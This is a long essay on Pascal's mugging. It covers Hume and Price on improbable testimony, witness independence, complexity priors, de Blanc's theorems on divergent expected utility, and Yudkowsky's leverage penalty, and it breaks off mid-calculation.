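David Hume gave the most famous rule for improbable testimony in his essay "Of Miracles" (1748), where he wrote that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event it reports. Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's “Of Miracles”*, tests the rule on a lottery of 1,000 tickets, reported by a newspaper clerk who gets the number right 99 per cent of the time. The paper prints 718. On the most natural reading of Hume's rule, the holder of ticket 718 should not believe the report, because the clerk's 1 per cent chance of error is larger than the ticket's 0.1 per cent chance of winning. Yet the correct odds that the ticket won are again 99 to 1, because a mistaken report could have given any of 999 wrong numbers, which Hume overlooked.

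His rule does work when there is only one way to be wrong. Millican describes a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test is right 99.9 per cent of the time, whether or not the person has the condition. If a billion people take it, 999 of the thousand who have the condition will test positive, along with 999,999 of those who don't, so a positive result has only a 1 in 1,002 chance of being right. Because the test can return only two answers, every error about a healthy person is a positive result.

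Millican repairs the rule by using *f*, the chance that this particular false report would occur. For the report to make an improbable event more likely than not, *f* must be smaller than the event's prior. The repaired rule is correct, but it is much less useful for arguing against miracles, because applying it requires finding out how often people falsely report that kind of event.

Richard Price, the minister who had arranged the publication of Bayes's theorem in 1763, answered Hume four years later. He imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon events, such as a woman giving birth to triplets or a man living to his hundredth year. A reader who rejects all nine reports because each event is rarer than a false report is treating a paper that is right six times in nine as if it were never right. Price's reply works here because he stipulated that two-thirds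 of the uncommon events the paper reports did happen. That figure is already the posterior probability, so the reader has no reason to lower it further because the events are rare.

Price went too far when he added that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". In his example, an honest witness who is mistaken one time in ten says that someone drew a black ball from a heap in the dark. Price gives the report odds of 9 to 1 whether the heap holds 33 black balls and 67 white ones or 1 black ball and 99 white ones. But for the second heap, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so the posterior odds are 1 to 11, not 9 to 1. Earman makes the same correction with one white ball among 1,000, where an equally reliable report of white has a 1 in 112 chance of being true.

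The mistake was to treat the heap like a lottery. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, finds that a low prior does not reduce a witness's credibility if it comes only from how specific the outcome is, as in a fair lottery. She also points out that a witness can lose credibility and still substantially confirm what he says. The man in the bar, for example, is almost certainly lying, yet his claim has made it a hundred times more likely that he won.

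Price did see that testimony is weaker when the witness has a motive to invent it. If we hear that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery, we believe it, but if we hear that it was number 1, we hesitate. The two are equally probable, but people are more tempted to invent the striking result. Or suppose that a group of friends has bet that a certain number will be drawn first. Someone who knows of the bet will have trouble convincing them that the number was drawn, even if he has no money in the bet. They would believe a stranger who had never heard of it, because he would have no reason to name that number unless it had been drawn.

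Bostrom's mugger is like the man who knows of the bet. He chose his number based on Pascal's credence, and he would have had reason to name it whether or not he had any powers.

Hume and Price disagreed about when testimony makes an event more likely than not, but the mugger's testimony fails to do so by either man's standard. However, the mugger never asked to be believed. Pascal thinks throughout that the man is almost certainly lying, and pays because of the remaining 10⁻¹⁶ probability that he is telling the truth. An agent that multiplies probabilities by stakes must therefore estimate how unlikely a claim is, even after establishing that it is incredible.

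### Which claims reach the agent

*f* depends on how the agent heard the claim as well as on who made it. Suppose that in a city of a million people, each resident without magic powers has a one in a million chance of claiming to have them this year. If the agent picks one resident at random and he makes the claim, the odds that he has magic powers can rise by a factor of a million.

Now suppose that the agent stays at home and reads a newspaper that reports whenever at least one resident has made the claim. Even if nobody in the city has powers, the chance of such a report is:

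1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

Reading it can therefore raise the odds that the city contains a real magician by a factor of at most 1/0.63, or about 1.6. The resident may have used the same words in both cases, but in the second the paper could look for them among a million people.

Most claims with enormous stakes reach people through a filter that favors surprising stories. Price remarked that newspapers mostly report uncommon facts. Hume thought that people love surprise and wonder and enjoy passing on stories that excite them, and that a believer may knowingly spread a false one "for the sake of promoting so holy a cause". True or not, a story about eternal torment spreads further than one about a mild inconvenience. So an agent should expect to hear many such stories even if all of them are false, and hearing one more should change its beliefs very little.

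Speakers also choose their listeners. A mugger prefers people who might pay, so an agent known to be willing to pay would attract more false claims, which would raise *f* for every claim it hears.

### Retelling

Testimony weakens further when it passes from person to person. Suppose a source is certain to make a claim if it is true and has a probability *f* = 0.01 of making it if it is false, so that hearing it directly from the source multiplies the odds by 100. The claim then passes through *k* people. Each person repeats what they heard with probability *r* = 0.9, and otherwise ignores it and says something of their own, which is the claim with probability 0.01.

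If the claim is false, the chance of hearing it at the end of the chain is still 0.01, because each relay leaves that figure unchanged: (0.9 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.01. If the claim is true, the chance starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0.01. Dividing one by the other gives:

likelihood ratio after *k* relays = 1 + *r*ᵏ × (1 − *f*)/*f* = 1 + 99 × 0.9ᵏ

| Relays | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
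| 1 | 90 |
| 10 | 35.5 |
| 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.003 |

As the chain gets longer, the likelihood ratio tends to 1, so the agent's credence approaches what it was before it heard the claim. Laplace found the same limit for a chain of witnesses to a draw from an urn. In this model, the claim never becomes evidence against itself, however long the chain is.

Real relays are also less impartial than these, since people who change a story usually make it more striking. If those who ignore what they heard make the claim half the time, instead of one time in a hundred, a single relay cuts the ratio from 100 to about 16, and ten cut it to about 2.

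In 1699 the mathematician John Craig used the decay of testimony to calculate when the world would end. He assumed that the evidence for the Gospels was fading at a steady rate and that Christ would return before it ran out. According to Laplace, this gave the world another 1,454 years. Hume replied in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that the links in this chain are printers and copyists, who can be relied on to reproduce the text faithfully. The formula supports his reply, since with *r* = 0.9999 a claim that started at 100 is still worth about 91 after a thousand relays.

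If an agent is choosing between two infinite rewards that are equally good and equally probable, even a poor chain of testimony is enough to settle the choice. A rumour that has passed through a hundred careless people still has a likelihood ratio of 1.003, and the agent would rearrange its whole life because of it.

### Witnesses and copies

Several witnesses can provide strong evidence together even if each provides only weak evidence. If they are independent, meaning that, given the facts, what one says does not affect the chance of what another says, their likelihood ratios multiply. Charles Babbage, who designed early computing machines, used this rule in 1838 to argue against Hume that however improbable a miracle is, some finite number of independent witnesses can make it credible, provided each tells the truth more often than not.

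Earman shows that even Babbage's condition is stronger than necessary. The witnesses need only be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. If each witness has a 60 per cent chance of reporting a miracle that never took place and a 70 per cent chance of reporting one that did, each report multiplies the odds that it happened by only 7/6. But if 299 such witnesses are independent and all report the miracle, it becomes more likely than not, even from a prior of 10⁻²⁰.

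Agreement between witnesses is strongest as evidence when they had many ways to disagree. Laplace considered two witnesses, one who tells the truth nine times in ten and another who does so seven times in ten. If both report that the same number was drawn from an urn of 100 numbers, the odds are 2,079 to 1 that they are right. With only two numbers in the urn, the odds would be 21 to 1. McGrew finds that agreement between independent witnesses can "give back" the credibility that one witness lost by reporting something improbable.

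The mugger could win Pascal over by bringing 299 friends if they were independent, but friends rarely are. Suppose the agent has credence *d* that, if the claim is false, they are all repeating a single story, and that someone would start such a story with probability *f*. Then if the claim is false, the probability that they all make it is at least *d* × *f*, so the likelihood ratio of their combined testimony is at most 1/(*df*). If *f* is 0.01 and *d* is one in a thousand, that limit is 100,000. Three fully independent witnesses, each with a ratio of 100, would have a combined ratio of a million, which makes them stronger evidence than a crowd of ten thousand who might have copied one another.

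*Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* reports that people who combine a large amount of evidence in their heads tend to double-count or overvalue redundant testimony, and may even treat contradictory testimony as corroboration. An ideal agent avoids these errors by calculating how probable the whole pattern of reports is on each hypothesis. It still needs a credence that the witnesses copied one another, and that credence often matters more than the number of witnesses.

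This helps explain Hume's verdicts. He said he would accept that the whole earth was dark for eight days in 1600 if authors in every language agreed on it and travellers brought home the same tradition from everywhere. But he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had come back to life a month after her burial, even if her physicians, the whole court and Parliament said so. He would put that testimony down to "the knavery and folly of men". Courtiers can conspire, or be taken in by the same impostor, far more easily than authors in every language can.

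Earman takes a similar view of people who say that aliens abducted them. Many of them draw much the same picture of their captors, which he attributes to their having watched the same television. Hundreds of millions of such witnesses would not convince him, though pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. His position is reasonable if the chance of a shared error is high enough, because beyond some point more witnesses add almost no evidence, while a different kind of evidence can still add a great deal.

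### Does a bigger promise make the speaker less truthful?

A popular reply to the mugging in online discussions treats the size of the promise as a reason to distrust it. According to this argument, the larger the number, the more likely it is that the speaker chose it for its size, to outbid other muggers or overwhelm the listener's doubts, and this becomes almost certain as the number grows. Someone who picks numbers for their effect doesn't care whether they are true, so the probability of his claim approaches zero. Some people add that the claim may end up less probable than if he had said nothing.

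Part of this is right. It explains why Pascal was sensible to trust an offer of 20,000 livres less than an offer of 100, even before he considered how much money the man was likely to have. It also identifies a real difference between the mugger and the newspaper, whose misprints aren't skewed towards large numbers. And making a claim can be evidence against it, as it is whenever *t* is smaller than *f*. But the agent's confidence that the speaker is lying isn't enough to show that *t* is smaller. The agent can be almost certain that the man in the bar is lying and still think his ticket is more likely to have won than it thought before he spoke.

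An honest Operator wants the wallet too, so he has the same reason as a liar to name an impressive number. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one reader suggested that someone who really could destroy a vast population would do well to exaggerate by a factor of ten or a hundred and ask for more than five dollars. Another replied that anyone who could really kill 3↑↑↑3 people might as well tell the truth, since that number is already large enough. Whichever is right, we would expect a huge number from a liar and an honest Operator alike, and to that extent it does little to tell them apart.

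The argument's main problem is that a motive to lie affects only *f*, which is a probability and so cannot exceed 1. If every powerless stranger on Earth made this promise to everyone he met, *f* would be 1 and the likelihood ratio would be *t*. If a real Operator would make the promise one time in a thousand, hearing it would then divide Pascal's odds by 1,000, and more dishonesty among strangers could not lower them further.

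This leaves a floor under Pascal's credence. If his prior was 10⁻²² for a promise of any size, and *t* is one in a thousand for all of them, his credence after hearing a promise is never below about 10⁻²⁵. The mugger, who lost nothing by waiting, offers 10²⁷ happy days for a wallet worth one:

expected gain = 10⁻²⁵ × 10²⁷ − 1 = 99 utils

If the agent's credence levels off anywhere above zero, the mugger can make up for the agent's growing suspicion by naming a larger number, which takes no effort. The agent then expects the same profit that persuaded Pascal the first time.

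The credence can also fall toward zero as the promised number of days grows, but too slowly to limit the expected reward. Suppose it is 10⁻¹⁶ divided by the square root of the number of days. The mugger's original offer of 10¹⁸ days is then worth far less than the wallet. But the expected reward is 10⁻¹⁶ times the square root of the number of days, which grows without limit, and at 10³⁶ days the expected gain is again 99 utils. The commenter who thought 3↑↑↑3 was plenty also argued that even if a listener were so sure of a lie that the chance of the truth was only 1 divided by the square root of 3↑↑↑3, the expected harm would still be unimaginably large.

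*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* compares how fast the probability shrinks with how fast the reward grows. If the probability shrinks more slowly, a mugger whose offer is refused can always find a larger one that the agent will accept. If it shrinks at least as fast, an agent that refuses a small offer will refuse larger ones too. Trusting bigger promises less is therefore not enough to protect the agent from the mugger. The agent has to trust a promise ten times as big no more than a tenth as much, at every size.

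Testimony alone is unlikely to produce such a fall. Since *f* cannot exceed 1, *t* would have to shrink in proportion to the promise, so that an Operator would be a billion times less likely to offer 10²⁷ days than 10¹⁸. He cannot name every number often, because there are infinitely many and their probabilities can add up to no more than 1. But he has no obvious reason to avoid huge numbers that are easy to say, and the mugger needs only one of those. If the agent's credence does fall fast enough, the main cause must be its prior probability that a stranger could deliver so much. One reason for such a prior, proposed by Robin Hanson, is that very few agents can be in a position to affect so many others.

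## Can the probability fall as fast as the promise grows?

Peter Baumann replied to Bostrom in the same issue of the journal *Analysis*. He objected that Pascal had named his probability before hearing the promise, which let the mugger pick a promise large enough to outweigh it. According to *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Baumann called a probability that doesn't depend on the size of the payout "extremely implausible". When the mugger asks his question again in Hiller and Hasan's sequel to the dialogue, Pascal refuses to answer, comparing the exchange to a contest to say the higher number, which the second player can always win.

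An ideal agent has less to fear from stating a probability before it hears the promise. It already has a credence that the mugger would keep each promise he might make. If he asks how likely he is to keep his next promise, the answer is an average of these credences, weighted by how likely he is to make each promise. A commenter on the forum post *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* imagines that the mugger then offers to do an easy card trick. Suppose the agent thought he was equally likely to promise the trick, which he would perform 80 per cent of the time, or quadrillions of years of life, which he would deliver with probability 10⁻³⁰. It could truthfully answer 40 per cent. If he then promised the years of life, its credence would drop to 10⁻³⁰, and it would not have to stick to its earlier answer.

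However, Bostrom's mugger asked for Pascal's credence that he would keep any promise, however extravagant. If Pascal has a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in an Operator who can and will keep every possible promise, his credence in each particular promise must be at least that high, apart from whatever he learns from the man's choice of number. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* makes this objection to Baumann. The same magic would supply any amount, so Pascal has to judge whether the man has the magic, and the amount hardly matters.

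Pascal could reply that he gives unlimited power no credence. Unlimited power is a stronger claim than the power to grant 10¹⁸ days, or 3↑↑↑3 days, and his credences in such finite powers can all be positive while shrinking towards zero as the powers grow. Zero credence in unlimited power would violate Regularity, but it would do as little harm as zero credence in a coin being exactly fair. If the man delivered 10¹⁸ days, Pascal could still come to believe that the man had that much power. So the laws of probability allow the credence to fall as fast as the promise grows, but it is harder to find a reason why it should.

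### A formula for every promise

Having failed to get a single figure, Hiller and Hasan's mugger asks for a formula that gives his chance of delivering *x* days of bliss, for every *x*. Pascal offers:

1 ÷ (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

This gives a credence of about one in a billion for a single day. For large *x*, the credence is almost exactly inversely proportional to the promise, so the expected reward always stays below a millionth of a day, and no promise is large enough to justify handing over the wallet.

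The mugger asks Pascal what handing over the wallet is worth before Pascal knows how many days he will be promised. Pascal guesses that the mugger will promise *n* days with probability 1/2ⁿ. He multiplies each possible number of days by the chance that the mugger promises it and the chance that he keeps the promise, then adds up the results. The total is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ days (the article prints half that).

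Then the mugger's Boss steps into the alley. She says that if he was going to promise *n* days, 2ⁿ others like him are silently promising the same, and he adds that each of them is presumably as likely to deliver as he is. Multiplying the reward by 2ⁿ cancels the 1/2ⁿ, which leaves:

sum over all *n* of *n* ÷ (10⁶ × (*n* + 1,000))

The terms of this sum rise towards a millionth of a day instead of shrinking to zero. Just over a million of them add up to one happy day, and the sum is infinite. Pascal protests that the Boss's story has only one chance in 10¹⁸ of being true, but an infinite sum divided by 10¹⁸ is still infinite.

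He therefore changes his formula to 1 ÷ (10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000)), and the total drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁸ days, even before he discounts the Boss's story. But the new formula only works against this Boss. If another arrived with 4ˣ associates, the total would be infinite again.

### Is the new formula ad hoc?

The mugger complains that Pascal was content with the first formula until he disliked the result. Pascal admits that he has no clear idea what the formula should look like, except that he wants the sum to stay finite. He concludes that he has four options, all bad. He can have a credence that never falls below some floor, and pay. He can let it fall in proportion to the reward, and pay once the Boss arrives. He can keep changing his formula or refuse to give one, both of which are ad hoc.

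An ideal agent does not have the last two options. It has credences whether or not it states them, and when a stranger walks into the alley, it can only update its prior, not replace it. That prior already covered Bosses and their associates.

The second option is better than Hiller and Hasan's Pascal thinks. The Boss's offer totals *x* × 2ˣ days. If Pascal had applied his first formula to this total, instead of to each mugger's share, the expected reward would have been about 3 × 10⁻⁸ days. It could never have reached a millionth of a day, however many associates she brought, because it is an average over possible offers that are each worth less than that. Her trick depends on the assumption that a crowd promising 2ˣ times as much is no less likely to deliver.

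Proportional credences do fail for rewards that nobody has promised. Suppose the agent has a credence of 10⁻⁹/2ⁿ that handing over the wallet will bring exactly 2ⁿ happy days, for every whole number *n*. Each possibility adds 10⁻⁹ of a day to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possibilities, so the total is infinite. The same happens in the St. Petersburg game, where a player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins 2ⁿ roubles for *n* heads. Each possible prize adds half a rouble to the expected value, so it is also infinite. The total is finite only if the agent's credences fall faster than the rewards grow.

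*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues against letting the probability fall faster than the promise grows. Suppose the mugger asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once, and promises a proportionally smaller reward each time. An agent whose credence falls faster than the promise grows might accept every small offer and refuse the large one, although the totals are the same. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a stranger who could not keep one large promise might still keep some of the small ones.

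A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposed ruling out the problem with an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", under which the probability of an event multiplied by its utility must stay below some limit, whatever the agent knows. If the limit can change with what the agent knows, a mugger may be able to raise it by making a larger claim. If the limit is fixed at, say, 1,000 utils, the agent must give anything worth 2,000 utils a probability below 50%, even while experiencing it. A better answer would start from a prior that people have some reason to accept even if they have never heard of the mugging.

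### What a complexity prior charges for a large number

The best-known candidate comes from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Ray Solomonoff turned this advice into a theory of prediction in 1964. Each hypothesis is a program that generates what the agent will observe, and a program *L* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, the chance of spelling it out by tossing a coin *L* times. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1. *Solomonoff induction* uses them as its prior and updates by Bayes' rule. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

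*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes Solomonoff's method as a weighted mixture of all the predictors that a computer can approximate from below. Some of these predictors stop making predictions, and no algorithm can find and remove them all, so the mixture's probabilities can add up to less than 1. An ideal agent could use the mixture exactly, though an ordinary computer can only approximate it.

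In return, the agent gets a guarantee that if its observations follow any computable probability law, it will not make many more errors, on average, than someone who knew the law from the start. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the method succeeds in the long run even with a very bad choice of programming language. But the mugger wants an answer tonight, when the choice of language can still matter a great deal, because a story that takes few bits in one language may take many in another.

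Under this prior, each extra bit in the mugger's story halves its weight, and each doubling of his promise makes up for one bit. A promise of *N* lives therefore offsets log₂ *N* bits:

| Promise | Bits of complexity needed to offset it |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ (Bostrom's final offer, in happy days) | 60 |
| A googol, 10¹⁰⁰ | 332 |
| A googolplex, 10 to the power of a googol | 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

Under a complexity prior, each extra bit needed to describe a claim roughly halves its probability, so about 332 bits would offset a promise of a googol lives. A computer uses that many bits to store about 40 characters of plain text. An exact description of the Seventh Dimension and its Operators could easily take more, so an agent with this prior might well refuse the offer. It could not refuse a googolplex lives on the same grounds, because the story would need far more bits than there are atoms in the known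 universe, and nobody could tell a story that long.

Naming a bigger number adds very little to a program's length. The number 3↑↑4, a tower of four threes, has about 3.6 trillion digits. A short program can produce it by starting with 3 and then, three times, raising 3 to the power of the latest result. Most numbers of that size have no description much shorter than their digits, which take about 12 trillion bits to store. A program for 3↑↑↑3 needs only one more rule, to repeat the tower-building step. That program would take longer than the age of the universe to finish, but the prior depends on a program's length, not its running time.

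The agent may not need even those few bits to describe the hypothesis. A program could describe a world in which an Operator listens to the number he has named and then delivers that many happy days. The program's length is the same whatever the number is, so its weight is a floor of the kind that Baumann wanted to avoid. Here the floor follows from a general preference for simple hypotheses.

### Why adding up to 1 is not enough

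A comment under *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* claims that an Occamian prior gives any statement involving a number *N* a probability of at most 1/*N*. The claim seems plausible because there are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities can add up to no more than 1, so large numbers would seem to have probabilities small enough to keep *N* × P(*N*) from growing without limit.

This is a mistake. Suppose a prior gives probability 2⁻ⁿ to *N* = 3↑↑*n*, a tower of *n* threes, and zero to every other number:

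| *n* | *N* = 3↑↑*n* | P(*N*) | *N* × P(*N*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 27 | 1/4 | 6.75 |
| 3 | 7,625,597,484,987 | 1/8 | about 953 billion |
| 4 | a number with 3.6 trillion digits | 1/16 | another number with 3.6 trillion digits |

The probabilities add up to exactly 1, yet the products grow almost as fast as the towers do. Adding up to 1 does imply that numbers *N* with probability at least 1/*N* are rare, because their reciprocals can add up to no more than 1. But the mugger can choose his number, so he needs only one such exception. Under a complexity prior, the exceptions include enormous numbers with short descriptions, such as 3↑↑↑3.

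*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* is also wrong to argue that Pascal cannot have a positive minimum credence for every possible offer because infinitely many such credences would add up to an absurd total. Each is a credence that the mugger would keep a particular promise if he made it. These credences don't have to add up to 1, because an honest Operator would keep all the promises.

### De Blanc's theorems

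The table shows that one particular prior gives an infinite expectation. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a whole class of priors has this problem. His agent faces an unknown function that turns whole numbers into whole numbers. It has tried finitely many inputs, seen the outputs, and is considering a new input. He makes three assumptions:

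- The agent gives positive credence to every computable function that fits what it has seen.
- There is a computable way to calculate, from a program's place in a list of all programs, a positive number that the agent's credence in that program's function never falls below. The credences themselves need not be computable.
- The utility of the outputs is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.

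Expected utility therefore does not converge for any untried input. A complexity prior meets the second assumption because a computer can measure a program's length L and calculate 2⁻ᴸ.

The proof relies on a sequence, B(*j*), that exceeds any given computable function at infinitely many values of *j*. B(*j*) is the largest number that any of the first *j* programs outputs when given the new input, leaving out programs that never finish.

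The Busy Beaver function is closely related, and it is easier to see why it grows so fast. BB(*k*) is the longest that any simple computing machine with *k* internal states runs before stopping, leaving out the machines that run forever. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) explains why no computable function *f* is always at least as large as BB. If one were, we could find out whether any given *k*-state machine ever stops by running it for *f*(*k*) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for every machine. BB(22) is already larger than Graham's number, which is itself far larger than 3↑↑↑↑3.

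De Blanc then turns each program in the list into a hypothesis about the unknown function that agrees with everything the agent has seen. For the new input, the hypothesis gives an output whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the number the program produces. A computer can carry out this conversion, so it can also calculate a lower bound on the agent's credence in each resulting hypothesis. One divided by that bound is a computable function, and B exceeds it infinitely often. Each time it does, some hypothesis has a utility larger in absolute value than one divided by its credence, so its credence times its utility is at least 1 in absolute value. The sum for expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of at least that size and cannot converge.

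The sum always converges if the utility function is bounded. De Blanc therefore concludes that, under his assumptions about credence, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step the agent performs an action and receives a perception, and a policy determines what it does after every possible history. It again gives every computable environment a positive credence with a computable floor. Its utility is *perception-determined*, meaning that it depends only on the endless sequence of perceptions the agent receives. The theorem also requires that utility be computably unbounded from above. Roughly, for any number, some finite run of perceptions that fits the agent's history so far guarantees a utility above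 that number, and a computer can verify the guarantee.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of any policy is either +∞ or undefined. If utility is instead computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is −∞ or undefined. If both hold, the expected utility is undefined, because the good possibilities add up to +∞ and the bad ones to −∞.

### The trouble before anyone speaks

Both proofs work without a mugger. They need only the agent's prior, its utility function and a finite history, which may be entirely ordinary. The agent's calculations break down even when it is deciding whether to have breakfast. The commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* who proposed the Anti-Mugging Axiom similarly wrote that if you are vulnerable to the mugger, you have "already been mugged by your own decision theory". For example, the agent has some credence that the next rock on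 the path is a superpowerful alien with strange demands.

Hiller and Hasan's mugger exploits this when he suggests to the reader that anyone can imagine he is secretly the next person they will meet, and should then give that person their wallet even though nobody has made them an offer.

Bostrom's arithmetic also fails. His Pascal expects to gain 99 utils because he compares a large finite number with the value of his wallet. If keeping the wallet and handing it over both have infinite or undefined expected utility, the difference between them is undefined, and the mugger can no longer show that his deal is a good one. Pascal's original wager also gave every act infinite expected utility, but only if the agent believed an infinite reward was possible, whereas here every possible reward is finite.

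An agent can't make the sum converge by comparing policies one environment at a time. The environments that de Blanc constructs ignore the agent's actions, so they give every policy the same utility and would cancel out of the comparison. But equally simple changes to those programs make the reward depend on the first action, such as handing over the wallet. The rewards still grow just as fast, so the difference in expected utility between handing over the wallet and keeping it also fails to converge.

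Yudkowsky imagined an artificial intelligence that reasoned by a limited version of Solomonoff induction. Unless the remote possibilities cancelled exactly, tiny differences between their probabilities would control everything it did. The standard mathematical model of such a system is Hutter's AIXI, an agent that uses a version of Solomonoff's mixture to pursue reward. De Blanc's theorem does not apply to the form Wyeth and Hutter describe, because that agent receives rewards from a finite set and discounts later ones so that the total cannot exceed a fixed amount. Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI to any continuous utility function, and with finitely many possible perceptions and actions, every such function is bounded. An unbounded goal, such as creating as many happy lives as possible, would remove this protection from the theorem.

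### Ways out of the theorems

De Blanc lists four assumptions that one could give up. Unbounded utility is the simplest to replace, since a cap on utility guarantees that expected utility converges under any prior.

Another assumption is that utility depends only on perceptions. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, because it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves. Without it the 2009 theorem no longer applies, but expected utility may still diverge, depending on the utility function. Dropping the assumption helps Bostrom's Pascal little, because he counts his own happy days, which are close to being perceptions.

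A third possibility is an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is unbounded but, he says, has a finite expectation. The expectation is finite under the prior he uses as an illustration, which gives the *i*-th program a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, but infinite under the complexity prior, which falls much more slowly. A typical large number *n* has a complexity of at least about log₂ *n* and a weight under the complexity prior of at least about 1/(*n* × (log₂ *n*)²). It therefore adds at least about 1/(*n* × log₂ *n*) to the expectation, and the sum of these terms is infinite.

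An agent could escape the 2007 theorem in this way only if the total value it placed on happy days grew more slowly than every unbounded computable function. It might, for example, value *n* days at *k* utils, where *k* is the smallest number for which BB(*k*) is at least *n*. Graham's number of happy days would then be worth at most 22 utils. This scale has no upper bound, but in practice it would be hard to distinguish from a bounded one.

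Finally, de Blanc suggests considering fewer hypotheses. An agent that gave zero credence to some computable worlds could avoid the divergence, but it could never come to believe that it lived in one of those worlds, even if it did. It would do better to keep them all and let its credence in some of them fall below any computable lower bound. Yudkowsky considered doing this by penalising programs that need a lot of time or memory. Simulating 3↑↑↑↑3 people takes at least 3↑↑↑↑3 steps, so a prior divided by the number of steps would shrink as fast as the stakes grew.

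Yudkowsky called this a hack and doubted that it was true. A rough simulation of one human mind takes far less computation than real quantum physics, so the agent would have reason to think that it was living in such a simulation and that the galaxies were only simulated points of light. Hanson's leverage penalty also ties the prior to the stakes, but it is based on the number of people one agent could affect, not on the computation needed to simulate them.

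## Should the agent doubt that it could matter so much?

Hanson, an economist, made his proposal in a 2007 comment under Yudkowsky's original post. Other readers had suggested giving a low prior to any world in which an enormous number of people are harmed. Hanson thought it more promising to assume that such harm has a "low correlation with what any random person claims to be able to effect". A world with 3↑↑↑↑3 people may be no less probable than a small one, but it is improbable that all their lives depend on what one particular agent does with five dollars.

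Yudkowsky at first took this for an arbitrary penalty. He changed his mind after another commenter, Michael Vassar, called the point "fairly trivially provable" and prompted him to look for the proof. If 3↑↑↑↑3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives, so someone else must decide the fate of nearly all of them. An agent that knows only that it is one of these people should therefore put its chance of being the decider at about 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3.

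The same reasoning is routine with smaller numbers. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one in 100 million chance that aliens will land next year and make a randomly chosen human the ruler of Earth. Its credence that it will become the ruler is eight billion times smaller, about 10⁻¹⁸, and forgetting to divide by eight billion would be an obvious mistake. On Hanson's view, people who take the mugger's offer seriously make the same mistake by forgetting to divide by 3↑↑↑↑3.

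### Counting the deciders

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) called this cut in the prior a *leverage penalty* and worked out the count more carefully. Because several people can share responsibility for an event, he allowed up to 10 people to decide any one matter. He also allowed a person's whole fate to be at stake up to 10 times in their life. On these assumptions, nobody's fate depends on more than 100 decisions by others.

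In a world of a million people, there are then at most 100 million cases of one person deciding another's fate. Anyone who decides the fates of 100,000 people accounts for 100,000 of these cases, so at most 1,000 people, or one in a thousand, can have that much power. This fraction doesn't depend on the size of the world, because doubling the population also doubles the maximum number of cases. In any finite world, the chance that a randomly chosen person decides the fates of *N* others is at most 100/*N*.

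Leaving out the factor of 100, suppose the agent starts with a credence of 1/*N* that it can save *N* people, and then receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of *R*. As long as the credence stays small, the expected number of lives saved is:

*N* × (*R*/*N*) = *R*

*N* has dropped out, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number. The count gives a reason for credence to fall in proportion to the promise, which Hiller and Hasan's Pascal wanted but could not justify.

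### The sky opens

*Pascal's Muggle* describes an agent with the same failing as the Muggles in the Harry Potter novels, who have no magic and usually fail to notice it. A shabby man claims to be a Matrix Lord, one of the beings who run our world as a simulation, and offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The agent refuses, saying that its prior probability of having so much influence is about one in a googolplex.

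The man's clothes turn into black robes with tiny galaxies moving inside them. A gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky, and people in the next street scream, so they can see it too. The agent still declines to pay. It would need about 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex, where each bit doubles the odds, and no human experience contains that many. The chance that all its neurons had rearranged themselves at random to fake the scene would always be greater than one in a googolplex. The agent is willing to believe that the man is a Matrix Lord, but nothing he does could convince it that paying him will save a googolplex people.

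A few days later, a colleague at the agent's physics institute brings it a new theory of dark energy. Her equations are simple and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. But if they are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people. Only about 100 billion humans have ever lived, so each person alive today would have at least a ten-trillionth of the influence over that future. The agent concludes that the equations must be wrong.

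This second scene slightly overstates the case against the penalty. The agent could accept the equations and reject some other step, by holding that humanity will never use dark energy in this way, or that the agent is itself one of the later people, living in a simulation of the past. But it would have to be so certain of one or the other that no evidence could change its mind, which is hardly better than rejecting good physics.

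### How much evidence is enough

Yudkowsky thought the penalty could lead to more sensible behaviour than this, and he began with the universe as it appears to be. There are about 10⁸⁰ atoms within reach, and he used the same figure as a rough stand-in for the number of centuries of life that the reachable galaxies could one day support. If the 10¹¹ humans who have lived on Earth determine what becomes of all that life, and each life has up to 10 deciding occasions, the prior for being one of those humans is:

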